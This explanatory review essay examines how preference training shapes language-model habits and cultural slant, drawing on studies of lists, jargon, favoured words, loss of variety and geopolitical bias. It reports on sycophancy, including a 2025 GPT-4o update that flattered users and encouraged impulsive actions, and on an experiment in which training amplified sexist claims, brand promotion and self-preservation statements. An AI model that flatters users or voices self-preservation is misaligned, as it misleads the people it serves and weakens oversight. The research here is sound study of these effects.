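Without a penalty, the ideal model would always write a list. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a 51 to 49 split, and call the loss of the minority's choice "preference collapse".

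Small preferences also accumulate. If a response has five features that each raise its reward by 0.08, its lead is 0.40, and with β at 0.1 its odds rise 55-fold. A single feature gets the same boost over five rounds of rating and training if each round starts from the previous round's model and raters' preference stays the same.

The drawback of a strong penalty is that it preserves the starting model's habits. With β at 1, a model that starts out using lists half the time ends up matching the raters' 52%, but one that starts at 90% stays at about 91%. Xiao and colleagues found that when they sampled two responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, so the outcome often depended on the starting model. They designed a different penalty to make the trained model's choices match the raters' split. With the same ratings, it reduced the mismatch from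 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure but lengthened the average response from 108 tokens to 254.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much the ideal solution changes any habit:

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's responses that show the habit, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for responses with and without it, and Z is the average for all responses. If the starting model never shows a habit, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify. When β is small, e^(r/β) grows so fast with r that a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

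### Length, lists and jargon

Longer responses often contain more useful material, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

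The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, their scores went against the majority human preference in 39.4% of pairs. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clear positive one with the reward models' scores (0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. Raters had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The jargon result gives a fitted difference of 0.18. A reward model could learn from such choices to treat technical words as a sign of quality, although the figures don't isolate style, since a response with jargon may also have come from a better model.

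Some habits match people's tastes more closely than others. In the controlled pairs, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so a chatbot that writes many lists may be giving raters what they like. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and there training seems to have exaggerated a weak pattern in the data.

With added training examples in which the exaggerated version loses, the reward models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores did not drop. Disagreement on vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the models had already matched people's taste for lists and the new examples overcorrected.

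Excessive length is still a problem in 2026, as the rubric-trained medical model studied by Mahmoud and colleagues showed. Its reward came from written criteria rather than raters' choices, so this habit can have more than one cause. The results on lists and jargon come from older reward models and may not hold for current ones.

### Confident tone

The evidence on confidence comes mostly from raters. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, crowdworkers gave assertive texts higher scores. A reward model fitted to such scores would probably rate assertive responses above cautious ones, and training would then make assertive responses more common. But Hosking and colleagues didn't train a model on their ratings, so they didn't test either of these effects.

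Rewards from automatic checks should weaken the habit of sounding confident in mathematics and programming, because a wrong answer fails the check however confident it sounds. They don't help with answers that can't be checked automatically, such as advice about a manager's mistake, so it is uncertain how much of the confidence of 2026 models comes from raters.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

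The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

As a made-up example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.22 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.10 higher, and training starts to increase flattery.

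OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar judgments. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the automatic tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add such tests to its launch process. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit the 500 million people from every culture who were using ChatGPT each week.

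Unlike hired raters, people who click a thumbs-up button see only one response, so they can't compare it with a franker one, and they are judging an answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters who write their own prompts reward agreement more, because any mistake the response endorses is their own, but they haven't tested this. If they're right, the same would apply to PRISM, whose participants rated their own conversations.

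Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others.

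A small majority for agreement isn't always enough to make a model agree more. When training changes the model only slightly, the direction of the change depends on the average log odds across pairs. Suppose raters favour the agreeing response by 52 to 48 in nine pairs, but favour the correction by 90 to 10 in the tenth. The average is (9 × 0.08 − 2.20) / 10, or about −0.15, so training reduces agreement even though most raters preferred it in nine of the ten pairs.

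Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires software that can reliably detect when a response endorses a false belief, and they haven't tried it in training. They show that the incentive for sycophancy persists in public reward models, but they don't measure how sycophantic the leading chatbots of late 2026 are.

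Replacing human raters with AI judges may not reduce flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The conventional reward models they tested chose it somewhat less often than people did.

### Favoured words

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and whose use in medical abstracts had risen sharply since 2020 without an obvious reason. They found no sign that these words were especially common in any variety of English they checked, which weakens the popular explanation that raters in Nigeria had taught the model their own variety. But most of the samples had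 only about a million words, too few to show much about rare words. An experiment on whether people prefer abstracts with these words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), gives better evidence. They took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B each continue every abstract from the middle. The Instruct version was also trained on example answers and preferences. The table shows how often some words appeared per million words.

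| Word | Base model | Instruct model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The base model produced about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means only one or two uses, and the largest percentages are unreliable because they rest on such small counts. "Radar" is probably on the list because a few abstracts were about radar. But the overall pattern is clear, since the Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

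To test whether raters favour such words, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write many versions of 50 abstracts. They removed versions containing the best-known "AI words", including "delve". They scored each remaining version by how many of the newly identified words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then chose 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different scores.

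The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in those regions. Each person compared 20 of the pairs. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the marked words 52.4% of the time.

A simple test makes this result highly significant (p < 0.01), but it treats every rating as independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings of the same pairs by the same people, which gives an estimate of 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The significance they report compares this estimate with zero instead of 50%. The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

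The results for "nuanced" also complicate the explanation. The word had the largest increase of all, yet participants chose the marked version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. Participants may have come to associate the word with AI, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

A 52.4% preference is also small compared with the change in the model. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the word appearing by 2.6, while Llama's use of "underscore" grew 29-fold. A weaker penalty or repeated training could account for the difference, but so could example answers that already contained the word.

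The comparison of models and the experiment give some support to the idea that feedback increases the use of certain words. They don't show that the raters' culture is responsible, because the experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere, which might have chosen the marked versions just as often. Juzek and Ward point out that the participants' age (30 on average) or the task could also explain the preference, since people skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Showing the same pairs to people of similar ages in Lagos, Manila and Chicago would help separate these explanations.

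Models in 2026 still use certain words unusually often, although the words differ between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models repeatedly use the name Elara in stories, while other models often use Elias.

### Sameness

A model can also give nearly the same answer every time, even when many answers would be acceptable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to raters preferring familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, and used a base model to measure how predictable each response was. The more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

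If α measures how strongly raters favour predictable text, the ideal trained model raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the starting model produces the first twice as often. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the trained model produces the first joke four times as often as the second. But when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer, in which case raters had a good reason to prefer it.

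Preference training is only one reason a model's responses become similar. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the first two stages. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

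| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from training on the example answers, which in the Think version were written by just two other models. Even the loss from DPO doesn't directly measure human raters' influence, since a GPT model judged some of the Instruct version's comparisons. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an earlier study that found example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Which training stage reduces variety apparently depends on the training data.

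Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The loss was especially large on PRISM's prompts, many of which concern contested topics. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on those prompts after learning from the example answers. For creative writing, both finished versions lost 63%, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A rater who compares two stories can't see that the model would give almost the same story to other users.

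This habit persists in 2026. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that repeated answers to one question are nearly identical, and *PRISM* (2026), a paper unrelated to the dataset of the same name, finds that models concentrate on a few familiar answers. Users can recover some variety by asking for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In the creative writing tests in *Verbalized Sampling*, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

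### Biases that come with better answers

These habits could all begin with something raters like. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can also amplify a habit raters don't like, if it usually appears in the better responses.

Researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. When two responses were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the training pairs built from its rankings, only the winning response contained "AI", compared with 0.1% where only the losing one did. When people made the choices in a survey using the same procedure, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

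The reward model didn't distinguish the feature that had caused the preference from the others. It scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. The researchers used the same method to amplify sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and statements about self-preservation, this time by picking the highest-scoring of several responses.

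Picking the best of 16 responses raised the share containing "AI" from 11% to 33% when those containing it were only slightly better than the rest, but didn't raise it when the two kinds were about equally good. Reward models from other developers slightly disfavoured the word, but they also increased its use because they correctly scored the better responses higher.

The available remedies reduced the bias but also reduced the improvement in quality. With two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the share of responses containing "AI" peaked at 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the share reached 100% and the win rate exceeded 90%.

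Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and quality into their model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. If they do, they could produce a cultural slant that no rater holds. For example, a language model trained on far more English advice that favours plain speaking might write that advice more fluently than advice to raise a mistake in private. Raters in Manila might then choose the advice to speak plainly because it is better written, and the reward model could learn to favour it from their choices, even though they would never recommend it themselves.

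## How much of a model's cultural slant comes from human ratings?

Suppose that in 80% of its answers, a finished chatbot advises users to correct a manager's mistake openly, whatever country they write from. Raters who preferred plain speaking could have caused this, but there are other possible causes. The pretraining text may contain this advice more often than any alternative. The people who wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning may have favoured it. The developer may also have a written rule that responses should encourage directness.

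Researchers often compare a finished model with its base model. If the finished model gives a particular piece of advice 80% of the time and the base model gives it 50% of the time, post-training added 30 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how much of that increase came from example answers, preference data or written rules, because post-training included all three.

Comparing copies of the model saved after each stage of training can help show where a cultural slant arose. But a written rule can shape the example answers, the instructions to raters and the criteria that AI judges apply, so its effect may appear at any stage. Some preference data contain no human ratings, so a slant that appears during preference training may have another source. Post-training can also bring out a preference that the base model already had but rarely expressed. Reward models similarly inherit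 preferences from the language models they start from.

### Dialects, languages and opinions in early chat models

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is an early comparison of models at different training stages. The researchers tested two base models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models built on them. For three of the chat models, they also had the version saved after supervised fine-tuning. These models are now outdated, but the study shows how much the stages can differ.

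The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the language model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models were right about 5% or 8% of the time, with little difference between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one Mistral model by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Across the chat models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training changed the results far less, so most of the gap came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

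Post-training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers were mainly targeting English. Ryan and colleagues attribute this partly to the example answers used in training. About 13% of Tülu 2's example answers were in languages other than English. Zephyr, whose example answers were 99.9% English, got worse on a question-answering test in six of the nine languages.

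To compare opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They compared the probability a model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. Afterward, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its answers were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and post-training widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The other chat models changed in similar ways.

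Human raters can't be the direct cause of the cultural slant in three of the four models, because those models learned from GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, so raters may have influenced them indirectly. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, but Meta never released the version from before preference training, so the researchers couldn't separate the raters' effect from that of the example answers.

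Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model used to train Starling, a chat model built on Mistral. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as answers. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But Starling itself ranked countries differently, much like the other models built on Mistral, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model's scores for countries had little chance to affect Starling.

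### Geopolitical bias in seven model families

Bladon and Bent (2026) attribute cultural slant to post-training in the title of their paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and finished versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

The models read short accounts of invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. The models had to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, the one that acted less justifiably, with no neutral option. The researchers filled in the names of eight real countries, swapped their order and averaged the results. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually gave opposite answers to the two questions, as they should if they favour one side.

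The score is the log odds of favouring China, so zero is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The table shows scores for the Chinese companies' models when prompted in English.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

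Qwen went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan and GLM also moved towards China, while Yi moved against it. The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. A Western model only had to move away from China to count. The French model Mistral counted even though its finished version also disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46). When prompted in French, it slightly favoured France (+0.45).

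The evidence for this pattern is thin. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032 with GLM and about 0.07 without it. The researchers leave GLM's base model out of their other claims because it may already have been trained on example answers.

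Bladon and Bent's study doesn't test the first half of its title, because it involves no raters and no preference data. Post-training also consists largely of learning from data, some of which other models wrote or judged. The "humans" could be the raters, the people who wrote the example answers, or the employees who set the company's rules. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't separate these stages or tell a deliberate policy from a side effect of training for something else.

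It is also possible that post-training only made existing preferences visible. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers, A and B, a combined probability of 0.04%, so its choice between them is almost no evidence of its preferences. Qwen provides better evidence against this possibility because its base model nearly always answered A or B and still showed no preference. But a base model can complete a multiple-choice question with a letter without relating that letter to the story.

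### Example answers and preference data

For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues further trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families to find out which stage of training matters. At many points during training, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side.

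Supervised fine-tuning changed models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the example answers. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Most of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

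The difference comes from the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Of 500 neutral conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions. A new model can therefore learn OpenAI's caution on immigration without any rater judging its answers. That caution may have come from OpenAI's raters or its written rules, which makes the original source even harder to trace.

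The researchers then continued training on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of AI judgments, and Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset of human judgments. They report that stances mostly stayed where supervised fine-tuning had left them, but there were some sizeable exceptions. The table shows how much UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's probability of a supportive answer under PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference).

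| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The 0.27 shift on climate action is larger than the 0.15 shift that Alpaca produced on immigration, so preference training can matter even with an ordinary dataset. On abortion, though, the human judgments changed the model about as little as the AI judgments did.

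Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the preferred and rejected responses usually taking nearly the same stance in both datasets. This fits the earlier finding that responses are often too alike for raters to express their values. To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting response always won, DPO raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing response always won, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

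The researchers attribute these differences to the design of the algorithms. But they trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, so the size of each training step may account for part of the gap. The experiment does show that comparisons can change a model's values when the responses differ in values. Human ratings could therefore have a stronger effect than they did in Anthropic's dataset.

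Bhatia and colleagues found that preferred and rejected responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. Tone is separate from stance in an answer about abortion, but it is much of what people from different cultures disagree about in advice on how to address a manager. Raters could therefore have more influence on a model's courtesy than on its politics. The experiment didn't measure courtesy, so it may be a poor guide to that influence.

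*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested saved training stages of Olmo 3.1 and found a bias towards harmless options that did begin with preference training. In the Instruct version, the bias did not change after supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply after DPO. In the closely related Olmo 3 Think model, which went through the same sequence of stages, it barely changed. This is probably because the Instruct comparisons, some of them made by AI judges, ranked chat responses, while the Think comparisons ranked the quality of reasoning. What is being compared seems to matter more than whether the model is trained on comparisons.

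### What is already in the base model

Bhatia and colleagues set pretraining aside. Two studies that examined it found slants that later stages largely preserve.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed social stereotypes through more than 780 saved copies of models. It compared the probability a model gives a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, with the probability it gives the same sentence when "diligent" replaces "lazy". In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Word pairs that occurred together more often in the pretraining text tended to produce stronger stereotypes.

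This method measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. Even if that is the sentence calling Italians lazy, a finished chatbot may decline to call them lazy when a user asks. Post-training could therefore change behaviour in conversation a good deal without changing this score.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared models' political stances with those in their training texts. The pretraining collections contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in Olmo 3's example answers and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. The researchers then asked three families of models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those in the models'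 answers. Most base models already showed this correlation.

A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the pretraining documents caused the models' stances, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that base models are neutral until they are trained on human feedback. The near-neutral base models in the geopolitical study don't contradict this correlation, because pretraining text may express clear views on welfare or migration without consistently favoring China or France in an airspace dispute.

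### Cultural norms against personal preferences

If raters everywhere rewarded individual choice, post-training should push all models towards it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested something close to this with scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a person's own preference and the model chooses which to follow. In one, a user who values honesty wonders whether to correct a coworker publicly where people expect indirect feedback.

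Instruction training moved models in different directions. Llama shifted strongly towards favouring personal preference over custom, and Qwen shifted slightly the same way. DeepSeek and especially Mistral shifted towards custom. The shifts don't match the developers' home countries, since Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions. This suggests that post-training doesn't push all models in the same cultural direction. Each developer used its own example answers, preference data and rules, so we can't tell from the study which of these caused the shifts.

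The finished models also allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed the custom more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. This could reflect knowledge of real differences or a stereotype. When Borah and colleagues put scenarios to people in five countries, participants agreed with each other least about their own country. The models often matched the majority's choice but poorly predicted how people's answers were split, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

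### Audits of current models

Audits of finished models show what slant reaches users, whatever its source. The largest recent one, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

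All four models made societies look too similar, with the spread of their estimates across societies only 43 to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write about those differences more openly. Some of the spread in the survey may come from differences in how people in each country use a rating scale, which would make the models' shortfall look larger than it is. Such habits explain the low correlations less convincingly, since a habit that raises or lowers all of a society's ratings equally should affect every behaviour, including flirting.

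When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But these default ratings weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. The default ratings are better described as the models' estimate of American opinion than as American opinion itself. They could come from English-language text, American raters or American rules, and the audit can't distinguish these sources.

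*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined advice instead of estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored how individualist the advice was from 1 to 5, and the study compared these scores with World Values Survey answers converted to the same range. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), and only for Japan was the advice less individualist than the survey answers (−0.43).

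A 3 from an AI judge describes a piece of advice, while a 3 from the survey might describe an attitude to divorce, so the size of the average gap means little. The pattern across countries is also partly automatic, because even if the models gave everyone identical advice, the gap would be largest where the survey score is lowest and smallest, or negative, where it is highest. Nigeria and Japan are at those two ends. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes, but uniform advice could also produce it. A third of the prompts for Nigeria were in English and didn't name the country, so they contained no sign that the user was Nigerian.

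The models' advice on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage was much more individualist than the survey answers, but their advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential (−0.26). A general preference for Western individualism wouldn't produce this pattern. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned the deference from workplace guides and management forums, which would make pretraining text its source, but didn't test the idea.

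The audit also shows that the effect of written rules is hard to detect from outside. Jeripity Venkata links Claude's individualism to the principles Anthropic uses in training, which include personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4, from a company with different rules, had nearly the same score. Either the two companies' rules have similar effects on such advice, or something else the models share explains the similar scores.

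In a smaller audit, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models the questions from Hofstede's survey of national culture and compared the results with scores for six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. The two DeepSeek models were further from China than from any of the other countries. Qwen favored China in the geopolitical study, but taking a country's side in a dispute is different from sharing its people's attitudes to work and authority.

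### Do the results depend on how researchers ask?

All of these measurements could partly reflect the form of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell put 180 survey questions to five leading models in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

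One study had language models judge job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six significantly altered the models' preferences on five of six cultural dimensions, but the effect was small, at most 0.088 on the study's measure. Changing the role in the prompt, for example from hiring manager to career coach, had effects of up to 0.367.

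Adding a neutral option made the most striking difference. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale that included one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared.

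The findings above differ in how well they withstand this objection.

| Finding | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models understate differences between societies (Eriksson and colleagues) | Question, rating scale, prompt language and model | Held throughout, though local languages reduced the shortfall |
| Example answers set a model's stances (Bhatia and colleagues) | Base model, dataset and AI judge | Held, with free-text answers |
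| Qwen favours China after post-training (Bladon and Bent) | Order, wording, an instruction to be neutral, and reasoning before the answer | Weaker with the instruction; nearly absent from its choices after reasoning |
| Chat models moved towards American opinion (Ryan and colleagues) | Chat model | Held across four models, in one question format |
| Most models are closest to the United States (Luther and Brown) | Model and the country named in the prompt | One question format, so untested |

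When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its probabilities still leaned towards China, but less than without the reasoning (+0.84 compared with +2.91). Its actual choices were almost evenly divided, because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. Bladon and Bent never offered a neutral option, so we don't know whether Qwen would take China's side if it could decline to choose. Post-training clearly changed how the model answers a forced question, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

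The dialect gap that Ryan and colleagues found is less exposed to this problem, since the secret word is a fact and the models didn't have to choose from a list of opinions. Both that gap and the stances in *Value Drifts* arose mainly from example answers. They are the best evidence that much of the cultural slant people attribute to raters begins before any rater compares two responses, although neither concerns manners.

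No study here isolates how much human ratings contribute to a model's cultural slant. To measure this, a developer could train separate copies of one fine-tuned model on ratings collected in different countries and under different guidelines. Repeating the experiment with a different set of example answers would show whether the effect of country or guidelines is large compared with the effect of the examples. Ali and colleagues came closest when they trained models on different demographic groups' ratings, but all their raters lived in Germany or the United States.
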